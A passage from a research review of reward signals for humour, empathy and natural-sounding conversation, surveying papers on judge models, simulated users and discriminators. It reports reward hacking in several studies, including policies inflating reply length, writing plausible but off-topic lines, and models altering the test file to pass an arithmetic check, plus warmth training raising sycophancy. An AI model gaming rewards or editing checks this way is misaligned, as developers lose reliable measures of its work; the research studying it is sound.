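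Lange picked these examples from the judge's worst errors, so they aren't typical. But people also disagreed with the judge about the cartoon captions. The judge rated captions from the model trained on the combined reward above human ones about 60% of the time. In a study with 46 participants who each ranked captions for up to 20 cartoons, people preferred the human caption to the model's 79% of the time. The human captions in the study came from the top 10%, so some of this gap is due to stronger competition. People also showed no clear preference between captions written before and after GRPO.

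Lange tried to fix the judge by adding meaningless strings, each scored zero, to its training data. The judge's accuracy on human-written captions fell from 81% to 62%, and strings such as the repeated "sorry" still beat natural captions. Larson's attempted fix, a fluency screen, also made the judging worse.

### Teaching a judge to find the point

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, had more success by teaching a model to explain the resolution. Their method, incongruity-resolution supervision, trains a model to choose between captions, not to write them. In the first of three stages, the model reads discussions and guides by people who write captions. In the second, it learns from worked examples that describe the scene, identify what is odd about it and explain which caption makes sense of the oddity. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba occupies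 an aeroplane seat. The right caption is a complaint that even if he is single-celled, he should have bought two seats, and the worked example explains how this applies an airline's rules to a microbe.

In the third stage, GRPO rewards the model for picking the right caption and using the required format. If the choice is right, the model can earn more for reasoning that refers to the picture's important details and for following style guidelines. A wrong choice earns neither bonus, so a well-written explanation can't make up for it.

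The table shows how often the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, picked the caption that the crowd preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pair of captions | Before training | After training | Non-experts | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference test | 55.6% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Ranked about 10th and 1,000th | 53.7% | 62.6% | 54.7% | 60% |
| Ranked about 30th and 300th | 50.3% | 50.9% | 52.3% | 40% |

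The first row shows a large improvement, which puts the model well ahead of the 21 non-experts. But that isn't enough to make the model a good reward, because replies from the same policy are often close in quality, and on the closest pairs the trained model did no better than guessing.

Tests on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version help show where the gain came from. After the first two stages, it scored 56.9% on the standard preference test. Rewarding only the right choice and format raised this to 58.0%, and adding both bonuses raised it to 64.4%. Asking the original model to reason step by step gave at most 55.3%. The theory therefore seems to have helped by directing the model's attention to useful evidence. But the training also depended on knowing which caption the crowd had preferred, and that information doesn't exist for a joke that a policy has just written.

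### The same theory as scores and as comparisons

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, also asked language models to judge jokes using humour theory, without training them for the task. In an early version, the judge rated incongruity, resolution, language and punchline from 1 to 5, and the ratings were converted to a score out of 100. Of about 12,000 scores, 88.5% were exactly 70. For 30.8% of the headlines, every joke got the same score. With GRPO, a reward like this would provide no training signal for nearly a third of the prompts.

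Other scales did little better. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of jokes scored between 13 and 16. On a scale from 0 to 100, some rambling jokes of about 160 words scored 87, while two that punned on experts "weighing in" scored 62. Ajayi and Mitra therefore switched to comparisons. The final judge reads two jokes on the same prompt, picks the funnier one or calls a tie, and labels what made the winner work and the loser fail.

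Three people judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, and it was 0.43 when the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was added to the group. On this small sample, the judge agreed with the people about as much as they agreed with each other. Its agreement with a second judge model was higher, at 0.51.

An earlier comparison prompt produced ties in about 62% of cases, but the theory may not be why the final version worked, because other parts of the prompt changed too. Ajayi and Mitra also rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because they picked their own jokes 75–88% of the time. For GPT-5, that isn't clear evidence of bias, since its jokes also won 84% of comparisons when Llama was the judge.

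### Theory in the training examples

The same two researchers also used theory to generate training jokes for a model. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), large models wrote jokes in six personas, each based on a theory or mechanism of humour: the Neurotic, the Cynic, the Observer, the Wordsmith, the Optimist and the Absurdist. For the eleven-hours message, the Wordsmith might pun on "commit", while the Neurotic might worry about what will break in hour twelve. Each persona wrote four jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the top ten.

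On a test of 400 varied prompts, this small model came third out of 15, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Further training on preferences didn't help. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the model was rated 1,128 after imitation alone and 1,124 after DPO. An offline relative of GRPO, which reweighted the existing jokes instead of scoring new ones, lowered the rating to 1,071. These results suggest that a model can learn much of this skill from varied examples, but they don't establish how well GRPO would work with new jokes.

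The test also favoured HumorGen because the judge that graded its jokes had selected its training examples. A second judge model gave a similar ranking, which reduces this concern, though the two models may have similar biases. There is little human evidence to support the main judge's ratings. On 60 pairs of good jokes, it matched the consensus of three people on 35 (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but if there were no ties, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight.

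When the small model also learned to write out its reasoning before the joke, its ratings usually fell. Ajayi and Mitra call this the "explainer trap", because the jokes tended to include their own explanations. This is compatible with worked reasoning having helped the caption judge, since a judge needs to identify why a joke works, but a joke often works better if the listener has to figure that out.

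### From captions to conversation

Most of these judges were trained or tested on captions, headlines and jokes written on request. Every candidate was an attempt to be funny, so the judges could not learn when a reply without a joke would be better.

There is some evidence that humour judgement transfers between formats. Without further training, Vural and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter caption judge improved from 43% to 75% on one two-panel comic task and from 29% to 63% on another. But these tasks still involve choosing the best text for a picture, and *HumorRank* included no interactive humour.

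Larson tested the transfer to conversation more directly, with a scorer called Jestimator. It learned from people's ratings of *New Yorker* captions and could rank captions from contests it hadn't seen. Larson then gave it the partner's messages in place of the cartoon descriptions and the policy's replies in place of the captions. Within each kind of provocation, such as teasing or complaining, the replies that Jestimator ranked higher tended to be those for which the audience model predicted less laughter.

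This doesn't establish which scorer was right, and given the trouble with "Haha!", the audience model is a poor standard. Larson reviewed pairs on which the two scorers disagreed. Larson had no preference in some pairs, where neither reply was funny, and favoured the audience model's choice more often in the rest. But this was one person's view of repetitive office talk, formed after seeing interim results.

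The test is still reason enough not to assume that a good judge of captions will be a good judge of conversation. A more informative version would show several people the whole exchange, include plain replies among the options, and let them answer that none was funny.

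## Rewarding emotional resonance

Several people reading a whole exchange can judge fairly well whether a joke in it worked. They can judge emotional resonance less reliably, because it depends on the recipient's own reaction. Suppose a user writes, "My manager presented my report as her own again. I just sat there." A model could identify the emotion as humiliation and still answer badly. It could also write a graceful paragraph about dignity at work that onlookers admire but the user finds preachy. Rewarding a model for recognising emotions or impressing onlookers may therefore do little to help it make the user feel understood.

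### Asking the recipient

*PAIR* (2026) tested a conversational agent that estimates a user's emotions as numbers during a live conversation. Users gave the agent an average of 5.45 out of 7 for how well it had understood them, and these ratings showed little relation to the accuracy of the estimates. Users never saw the estimates, and said they felt understood when the agent clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before offering advice. Most ratings were fairly high, which makes any link with accuracy harder to detect, but the result is still a reason not to reward correct emotion labels alone.

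In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants also credited chatbots with understanding when the replies went beyond repeating their words, recalled relevant details or picked up on a feeling they hadn't stated, even though they doubted that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them. Stock phrases may still help, though. *Generative Confidants* (2026) found that chatbots usually began with lines such as "It sounds like you're going through...", and suggests that this reflection of feelings probably made some participants feel heard.

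*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a dataset that contains both speakers' reactions to replies and onlookers' guesses at those reactions. In the original study, 501 speakers recorded an account of a complex personal situation, and 233 other people wrote replies to some of the accounts. The speakers rated how heard the replies made them feel. Later, 1,449 onlookers rated how far each reply would make the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. A judge model trained on the onlookers' ratings would learn to predict onlookers' guesses rather than speakers' reactions.

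Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked recipients directly. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI's short empathic replies were rated 0.55 standard deviations higher than people's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. But in most of the studies in the meta-analysis, participants didn't know who was replying and had no choice about it.

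In two of their experiments, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their choice. Participants texted for five minutes with either another participant or an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), and knew which kind of partner they had. Both kinds of partner had been told to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, participants rated the empathy they had experienced, their enjoyment and satisfaction, and how much they wanted to continue. The final analysis covered 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a person.

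The AI did better only among people who had chosen it. This is strong evidence that the reply's text isn't the only thing that matters, because people were randomly assigned to get their choice or not. A reward model given only the conversation can't directly detect whether the user wanted to talk to a machine. Beliefs about the source matter too. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt more heard when they thought a reply came from a person, regardless of who had written it.

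People's choices are also an imperfect measure of resonance. In a study by Shi, Fang and colleagues, talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose an AI again, even if they had originally asked for a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a different mismatch, between people's choices and their ratings.

### A simulated user with a hidden need

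Asking a person after every training conversation would be far too slow. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays someone with a problem and keeps a running score of how they feel. Training works as follows:

1. A language model invents a character from three lines of everyday dialogue and some personality traits. It then writes a backstory, which covers what happened, who is in conflict and what the character has already tried. The backstory is built around a hidden intention and specifies which kinds of reply would raise or lower the character's mood.
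2. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the policy replies.
3. A prompt tells the simulator to work out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. The simulator finishes with a number from −10 to +10, which changes an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100.
4. A second prompt tells the simulator to write the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score. The message may hint at the hidden intention but mustn't reveal it.
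5. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, falls to the bottom of the scale or hits a limit on turns (the paper gives both eight and ten). The reward is the final score divided by 100.

In symbols, if $e_T$ is the emotion score after the last turn, the reward is $r = e_T/100$.

The 500 training scenarios use eight hidden intentions. Half call for a mainly emotional response: attentive listening, deep empathy, praise, or agreement that the user wasn't at fault. In the other half, the user wants practical advice, help with self-reflection, a critical analysis of the problem, or an explanation of other people's behaviour.

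Suppose two simulated users open with the message about the report, each with a starting score of 50. One wants to vent and the other wants advice. The policy replies, "Again? That's infuriating. What was going through your head while she was presenting it?" This invites the first user to carry on, so their score might rise by 8 to 58. It offers the second user sympathy but no help, so their score might fall by 2 to 48. The same reply gets different scores, and nothing in the opening message shows which user wants advice.

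The user's next message might show whether they want to vent or get advice. If the second user answers, "Mostly that my review is on Friday", that suggests they want advice, and a policy can respond accordingly. The table shows three policies over five turns, using invented but plausible changes. When the user wants to vent, listening gives +8 and advice gives −5; when the user wants advice, listening gives −2 and advice gives +7.

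| Policy | Final score, wants to vent | Final score, wants advice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always listens | 90 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Always advises | 25 | 85 | 0.55 |
| Listens once, then follows the user's hint | 90 | 76 | 0.83 |

The policy that works out what each user needs earns a higher reward, but this depends on the simulator deducting points for replies that don't suit that need. If the user who wants advice gained 4 points from each sympathetic reply instead of losing 2, the policy that always listens would average 0.80 and would gain little by learning to notice the hint.

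### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. "Verifiable" here means that the score comes from a fixed procedure whose steps a developer can read and trace back to the character's profile. There is no known right answer to check the score against, as there is in mathematics. A language model estimates how a character, also invented by a language model, feels after the reply, and no person confirms that they would have felt better.

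Wang, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy. This makes the score a reasonable starting proxy, but it doesn't show that the correlation holds after a policy has been trained to raise the score.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received much higher scores from the simulator after training. The best version was trained with proximal policy optimisation and wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

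| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached 100 | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 76.6% |

GRPO with written reasoning reached 72.0. Without the reasoning step, the two algorithms reached 61.7 and 68.3, and the replies tended towards safe lines such as "I'm here for you".

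The test used 100 new scenarios, but by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. The policy clearly learned to satisfy this simulator in situations it hadn't seen. The other evidence about empathy also came from language models, including DeepSeek-V3, so the experiment can't show how much better a person would have felt.

The simulator may also have given high scores too easily. During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare, although half of the simulated users wanted something of that sort. Wang, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward stopped the policy from using advice as a shortcut. But they also say their standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't fit the user's goal, much like the example above in which sympathy always earns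 4 points.

They also built a stricter simulator, which revealed less about itself and raised its score only when a reply addressed its goal. It reacted positively to 33% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the standard simulator. When tested on the strict simulator, the policy trained on it scored 44.7, while the policy trained on the standard simulator scored 59.6. The standard simulator's policy had therefore learned something more useful than flattery, or at least something that also worked on the strict simulator. Training with the strict simulator probably worked worse because a weak policy rarely got a positive reaction from it and so had little to learn from.

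### A judge that infers the need

Real users, unlike simulated ones, don't come with a written description of what they need. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to build an empathy reward based on needs inferred from the conversation. They used it with a separate reward for human-likeness to train a companion model with 32 billion parameters.

They distrust annotators because nobody can fully take another person's point of view. An expressive user may enjoy a reply that a more guarded one finds intrusive, and an annotator will tend to judge by their own reaction. They also think that asking users about their preferences doesn't solve the problem, because people often lack stable insight into what they need. Someone who says they like enthusiastic, emotional replies may want calm, practical guidance in a stressful week.

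Their judge therefore reads the recent conversation, infers a profile of the user at that moment, and decides whether the reply's approach suits that profile. If the user with the stolen report has been asking short questions about Friday's review, the judge might infer that they want a plan and mark down a long paragraph of sympathy. This inference can be wrong, and no user corrects it during training. But when the team built the judge's training data, the annotator who had originally worked on each dialogue checked the model's analysis of it.

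The reward is 1 if the judge rates the policy's reply as more likely than a reference answer to be what the user needs, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers, and the team chose ones graded 3 out of 5. These answers serve as anchors, like those in Beam's training, so the judge doesn't have to score empathy on an absolute scale, and a merely acceptable reply gets no reward.

The team tested the value of reference answers with WorldPM, a conventional reward model. After further training on the team's data, WorldPM picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. The team's own judge scored 93% under a stricter rule that required the right choice in both orders. Yet WorldPM worked poorly as a reward because it favoured long replies, and the policy was soon writing up to the maximum length. This reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples without reference answers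 and about 4,000 with them, so the reference answers delayed it but did not prevent it. Replacing WorldPM's continuous probability with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it. Training with the team's own judge showed no such spike in length, although that judge's accuracy fell to 69% on replies from a model that was not in its training data. A policy's replies could become similarly unfamiliar to the judge as training changes them.

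Zhang, Sun and colleagues also criticise SAGE, the framework behind RLVER's simulated users, for having one model both converse and score, which they warn risks bias and collusion. If the simulator has just written "Thank you, that really helps", a higher score on the next turn is consistent with what it just said, whatever the next reply is like. Larson found a similar effect, in which a partner's laughter raised the humour score of later replies. RLVER uses separate prompts for conversing and scoring, but the same model answers both, and the emotional analysis feeds into the next message.

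Echo-N1's own evaluation uses one model to play the user without access to the scoring criteria, another to direct the plot, and a third to list evidence of progress or harm before assigning a score. These roles are not fully separate, because the director receives the scores and can instruct the actor to become more defensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers and also acts as the judge, so the training and the test may reward some of the same qualities. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated scenarios, while the model it started from succeeded in none. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it again comes from tests with simulated users.

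Echo-N1's score on a private test of memory, consistency and common sense fell from 45 to 29 after supervised fine-tuning and recovered to only 35 after reinforcement learning. The drop came before the empathy reward was in use, and the team attributes it to training data dominated by role play.

### Does warmth make models less accurate?

The best-known evidence that training for warmth reduces reliability comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had every reply in 1,617 real conversations with language models (3,667 message pairs) rewritten to be warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

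The headline finding is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, though the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The increase grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. RLVER's steady mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that its training avoids this kind of error.

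Comparing a warm model with the original shows the effect of the whole training procedure, but not which part caused it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also trained models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The published version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), reports this control for three models, whose error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always raise error rates, and the style of the replies matters. But the paper acknowledges that cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. Direct, concise replies might improve accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by the conversations themselves.

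In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies, as the missing neutral control, and once with warm rewrites. The table gives scores out of 100 for the original model, the neutral version and the warm version, in that order. The honesty test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

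| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 74, 65, 65 | 82, 73, 76 | 73, 70, 71 |
| Trivia | 66, 64, 60 | 54, 49, 45 | 49, 35, 44 |
| Medical questions | 59, 57, 56 | 66, 63, 62 | 68, 58, 59 |
| Honesty | 50, 34, 42 | 31, 63, 65 | 68, 42, 57 |

On the first three tests, the neutral models lost 6.3 points on average and the warm models lost 5.9. This comparison isolates the effect of the warm rewriting better than the cold control does, and here the rewriting added no overall loss. A drop in accuracy after warmth training therefore may not be caused by the warmth.

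Ibrahim and colleagues may still be right about their own models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have done more damage regardless of warmth and left less for warmth to add. They also didn't run the neutral models on their tests with emotional messages, so the control doesn't cover the larger effect with sad users. And Ibrahim and colleagues found similar, though weaker and less consistent, losses when they told two models to be warm in a system prompt without any training, so a shift in training data can't explain those losses.

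Some of Shi, Mehreen and colleagues' results also count against uniform warmth. They built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Models trained on either version mostly kept their accuracy, but on the honesty test the uniformly warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points below the ones with varied tone. Both versions had the same user messages, so the replies probably caused the gap, and warmth seems riskier in replies to people who are wrong than to people who are upset.

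The same team then ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model RLVER had used, on 3,000 emotional messages. A judge model scored each reply on how well it showed an understanding of the user's perspective, how warm it was and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so warm wording can't make up for misreading the user.

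Empathy on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and the honesty score from 26% to 20%, while most other scores barely moved. An empathy-centred run can therefore come with losses in factual recall, but we can't tell whether the empathy reward caused them, because there was no matching run with a neutral reward. The evidence on honesty is particularly weak, since the 6-point drop is only seven or eight answers on a 125-item test, and the team trained only one model, once.

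Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, raise the same question about safety. They report that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found similar refusal rates before and after such training. To test whether the training data cause the problem, they made the users in the training conversations disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. Such examples could teach a model to stay kind without giving in.

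An empathy score can reward a model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the simulated user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the score rises when the model says so. A developer could give no reward to replies that endorse something false, and use the empathy score only to rank the rest. With real users, this works only for claims that someone can check, such as medical facts. In a simulated conversation, the backstory states what happened, so a separate judge could use it to check whether a reply endorses something false.

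## Rewarding conversational naturalness

Naturalness looks easier to reward than empathy because vast records of ordinary conversation already exist, and developers usually know that a person wrote every line. They usually train a model to distinguish these records from machine dialogue, then reward the policy for text that the model classifies as human. This method doesn't require a written definition of naturalness, but it rewards human-likeness, which is only one sense of "natural".

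### A score built from Turing tests

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) built an unusually transparent reward of this kind. They started from published transcripts of Turing tests, in which an investigator chats with two unseen partners and decides which one is human. After dropping games with very short conversations, they had 557, each with one human and one language model. Investigators picked the human in only 54.58% of them.

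The investigators' explanations were often wrong, so Hasan and colleagues had GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guess which partner was human and give three to five reasons. GPT-5 guessed correctly in 64.81% of games. Its 2,735 reasons overlapped heavily, and the team condensed them into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style".

GPT-5 then rated each conversation separately on every trait, from 1 to 5. From these ratings, a logistic model learned how much weight to give each trait when predicting whether the partner was human. It was right about 77.47% of conversations held out from the fitting. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights barely changed this, at 77.12%. The resulting score is

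$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i a_i - 2.662$$

where $a_i$ is a conversation's rating on a trait and $w_i$ is the trait's weight. The sigmoid of the score is the estimated probability that the partner was human.

The accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the traits came from the same games. But the score also separated human partners from GPT-3.5, a much older model, in 146 medical conversations from another study. The human partners averaged −1.66 and GPT-3.5 averaged −4.68.

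The table shows how the score changes when one rating rises by three points and the others stay the same. The last column assumes that the model favoured no outcome beforehand.

| Trait | Weight | Change in score | Estimated chance of a human, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.3736 | +4.12 | 98% |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.7079 | +2.12 | 89% |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.3120 | −0.94 | 28% |
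| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.7266 | −2.18 | 10% |

Suppose the git joke is rated 1 for typos, 4 for humour and 5 for idiomatic phrasing, while "grats, finaly works" is rated 4, 1 and 2 on the same three features. If the other 13 ratings are equal, the misspelt reply scores 5.24 points higher, which is more than the average gap between people and GPT-3.5 in the medical conversations.

### What a minus sign means

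The negative weights on humour and idiomatic phrasing seem odd, since GPT-5 had listed both as signs of a person. But a weight in a logistic model measures what a trait adds once the other ratings are known, and these traits overlap. Casual conversations, for example, tend to contain more jokes. The negative weights therefore don't show that people dislike these traits, or even that models use them more. The invented counts below show how overlap can produce a negative weight.

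| Conversations | Human partner joked | Machine partner joked |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Formal | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 42 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

People joke more than machines overall because more of their conversations are casual. But among equally casual conversations, those with a joke are more likely to come from a machine. A model that controls for casualness will therefore give jokes a negative weight.

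This does no harm when the model only classifies existing conversations. In training, however, the policy can raise its score just by dropping its jokes. In the invented example, people joke more often than machines, so dropping jokes would make the policy less like people. If a developer combined this score with a humour reward, the score would penalise the jokes that the reward was meant to encourage.

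Some of the negative weights in *HAL* may have other causes. GPT-5 guessed wrong in about a third of the games, so some of its "human" traits probably describe machines. Models trying to pass as people may also overuse slang and jokes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weights make the traits harder to interpret, and suggest constraining the weights in future. Forbidding negative weights would remove the penalty on humour, but would probably reduce accuracy.

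### From the score to a model

To train on the score, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients and had a range of models write dialogues for each. GPT-5 rated the dialogues on the 16 traits. Where two dialogues for the same patient had clearly different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example. The team used these 7,175 pairs to train seven open models with DPO, and the score rose for all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the biggest change was towards brief, casual replies, which carry the largest weight in the score. Its ratings on several traits also became less varied.

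The team then asked 69 people to play a doctor, talk to two chatbots playing the same patient, and judge which seemed more human. This produced 326 usable comparisons. The trained Qwen model had a win rate of 61.78%, its base version 53.62% and GPT-4o-mini 34.29%. Ties and less certain verdicts earned partial credit.

Each win rate is an average over two opponents, so the 8-point difference does not come from comparing the trained model directly with its base. The published counts imply that only 108 comparisons were between those two models. Their Elo ratings, 1,557 and 1,519, predict that the trained model would take about 55% of the points in a direct match, but the standard error for 108 comparisons could be nearly 5 percentage points. The training probably helped, but the evidence for a large improvement is weak.

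Afterwards, 55 participants explained how they had decided. Brevity came up in 22 answers, recognisable AI habits such as long dashes in 18, excessive politeness or formality in 17, and imperfections such as filler words in 11. The chatbots in this test were playing patients, so the aim was to sound like a person. An assistant could usefully be brief and avoid excessive politeness, but it has no obvious reason to make typing errors.

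### A human-sounding reply to the wrong message

The human-likeness reward for Echo-N1, the companion model from the previous section, came from a judge model that gave each reply 1 if it seemed more likely to come from a person than from a machine, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues first used leading general-purpose models as the judge, but the reward kept rising while the policy's replies grew stranger. The judges also did poorly in a separate test on human and machine text, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only 42%, 44% and 51% of the time.

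The team then trained its own judge on single lines by people and models, without the surrounding conversations. This judge was right 91% of the time, but the policy exploited it too, by writing lines that sounded natural but made little sense in context. For example, if a user writes that their manager has taken credit for their report again, the reply "ugh i need a coffee first" could have come from a person, and nothing in the reply alone shows that it ignores the user's message.

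Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another judge with two further kinds of data. In the first, they took human conversations and sometimes replaced the last reply with a model's, so that the judge had to compare the reply with what came before. In the second, they swapped the last user messages of two conversations and left the replies in place, so that a human reply followed the wrong message and the judge could not rely on style alone.

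| Judge | Ordinary test | Strange replies from the failed run | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply alone | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe reward hacking |
| Reads the conversation too | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

The judge that failed in training looks much better on these tests. The strange replies came from a policy that had exploited a different judge, so recognising them did not guarantee that this judge would resist new exploits. A developer choosing between judges needs to do at least a short training run with each, because testing them on old exploits can favour the wrong one.

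The reward's contribution is less clear. The base model scored 2.85 on the human-likeness part of a public role-play test, compared with 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.12 for the final model. Most of the gain therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, before either reward was used.

### Retraining the judge during the run

If the judge is fixed, the policy has the whole training run to find the judge's weaknesses. An adversarial discriminator, by contrast, is a classifier that the developer keeps retraining during the run on human text and the policy's latest output. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its text as human. If the policy develops a tic, the discriminator can learn to recognise it as a sign of machine text in the next round of retraining.

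For a feature $z$ of the text, the ideal discriminator gives the probability

$$D(z) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(z)}{p_{\text{human}}(z) + p_{\text{policy}}(z)}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. An ominous story then gets $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or about 0.17, and any other story gets $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or about 0.64. The reward pushes the policy away from ominous stories until they make up only 10% of its output, when both kinds get 0.5. The score in *HAL* has no such stopping point, because another typo raises it by the same amount even if the policy already makes more typos than people do.

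The percentages in this example are close to real ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to write stories that a judge model would prefer to human ones, and more than half of the results were ominous. They then multiplied two signals:

$$\text{reward} = \text{passes the main check (1 or 0)} \times D(z)$$

The main check for stories was the judge model's verdict. Training with the combined reward raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a stronger model, GPT-5.5. Training on the verdict alone raised the win rate slightly more, but the stories were less varied and less like human ones in features such as tone and pacing.

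The method also worked where the main check was easy to cheat. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also alter the file that tested its answer. Models trained on the test result cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the discriminator, cheating appeared around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because retraining had taught the discriminator to recognise altered files. When Damani and colleagues added the signals instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer could still earn points for passing the altered test.

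However, the discriminator can learn the wrong difference. Given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when Damani and colleagues had a language model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only those descriptions. Deciding what to leave out would be harder for conversation, because length and wording are a large part of what makes a reply sound scripted.

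### A policy that plays the user

*Right in the Right Way* tested its method on stories and code, not chat. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used a discriminator for conversation in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, but the model they trained, UserLM-2.0, simulates the user. Given a task, such as getting help with a document, it writes the messages a person might send to an AI assistant. Developers need such models to test and train assistants, and RLVER used simulated users for training.

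The naturalness reward was 1 if a small discriminator gave the simulated user's messages more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. The discriminator read the task and all the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Every 25 training steps, the team retrained it on real conversations and a mixture of recent and older simulated ones. The simulated user was also rewarded for conveying the whole task and ending the conversation at the right time. The team multiplied the total reward by the result of a basic quality check, so a simulated user that repeated itself word for word or started acting as the assistant received nothing.

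When the team left the discriminator fixed, the policy reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The table compares the alternatives. A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors scored it as more likely human than not.

| Training | Conversations that passed as human |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.2% |
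| Reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |
| Judge model scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Judge model comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards did worse than using no naturalness reward. This is strong evidence that adding a rough measure of naturalness can do harm.

The retrained discriminator mainly preserved the naturalness that the model had already learned by imitation. On the strictest detector, which the team trained separately to recognise each simulator, the average estimated chance of being human even fell, from 25.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.4%. The main gain was in task performance, as the simulated user conveyed 88% of the required information, up from 76%, and no longer had to sound like a machine to do so.

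Gul and colleagues also measured how people spread a request over a conversation. Real users gave about 56% of the relevant information in their first message, while two ordinary assistant models told to act as users gave 70–77%. Real users used a median of 34 words for each part of a task, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A judge that reads one message at a time can't detect when someone gives too much information too early.

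### Predicting what a person would say

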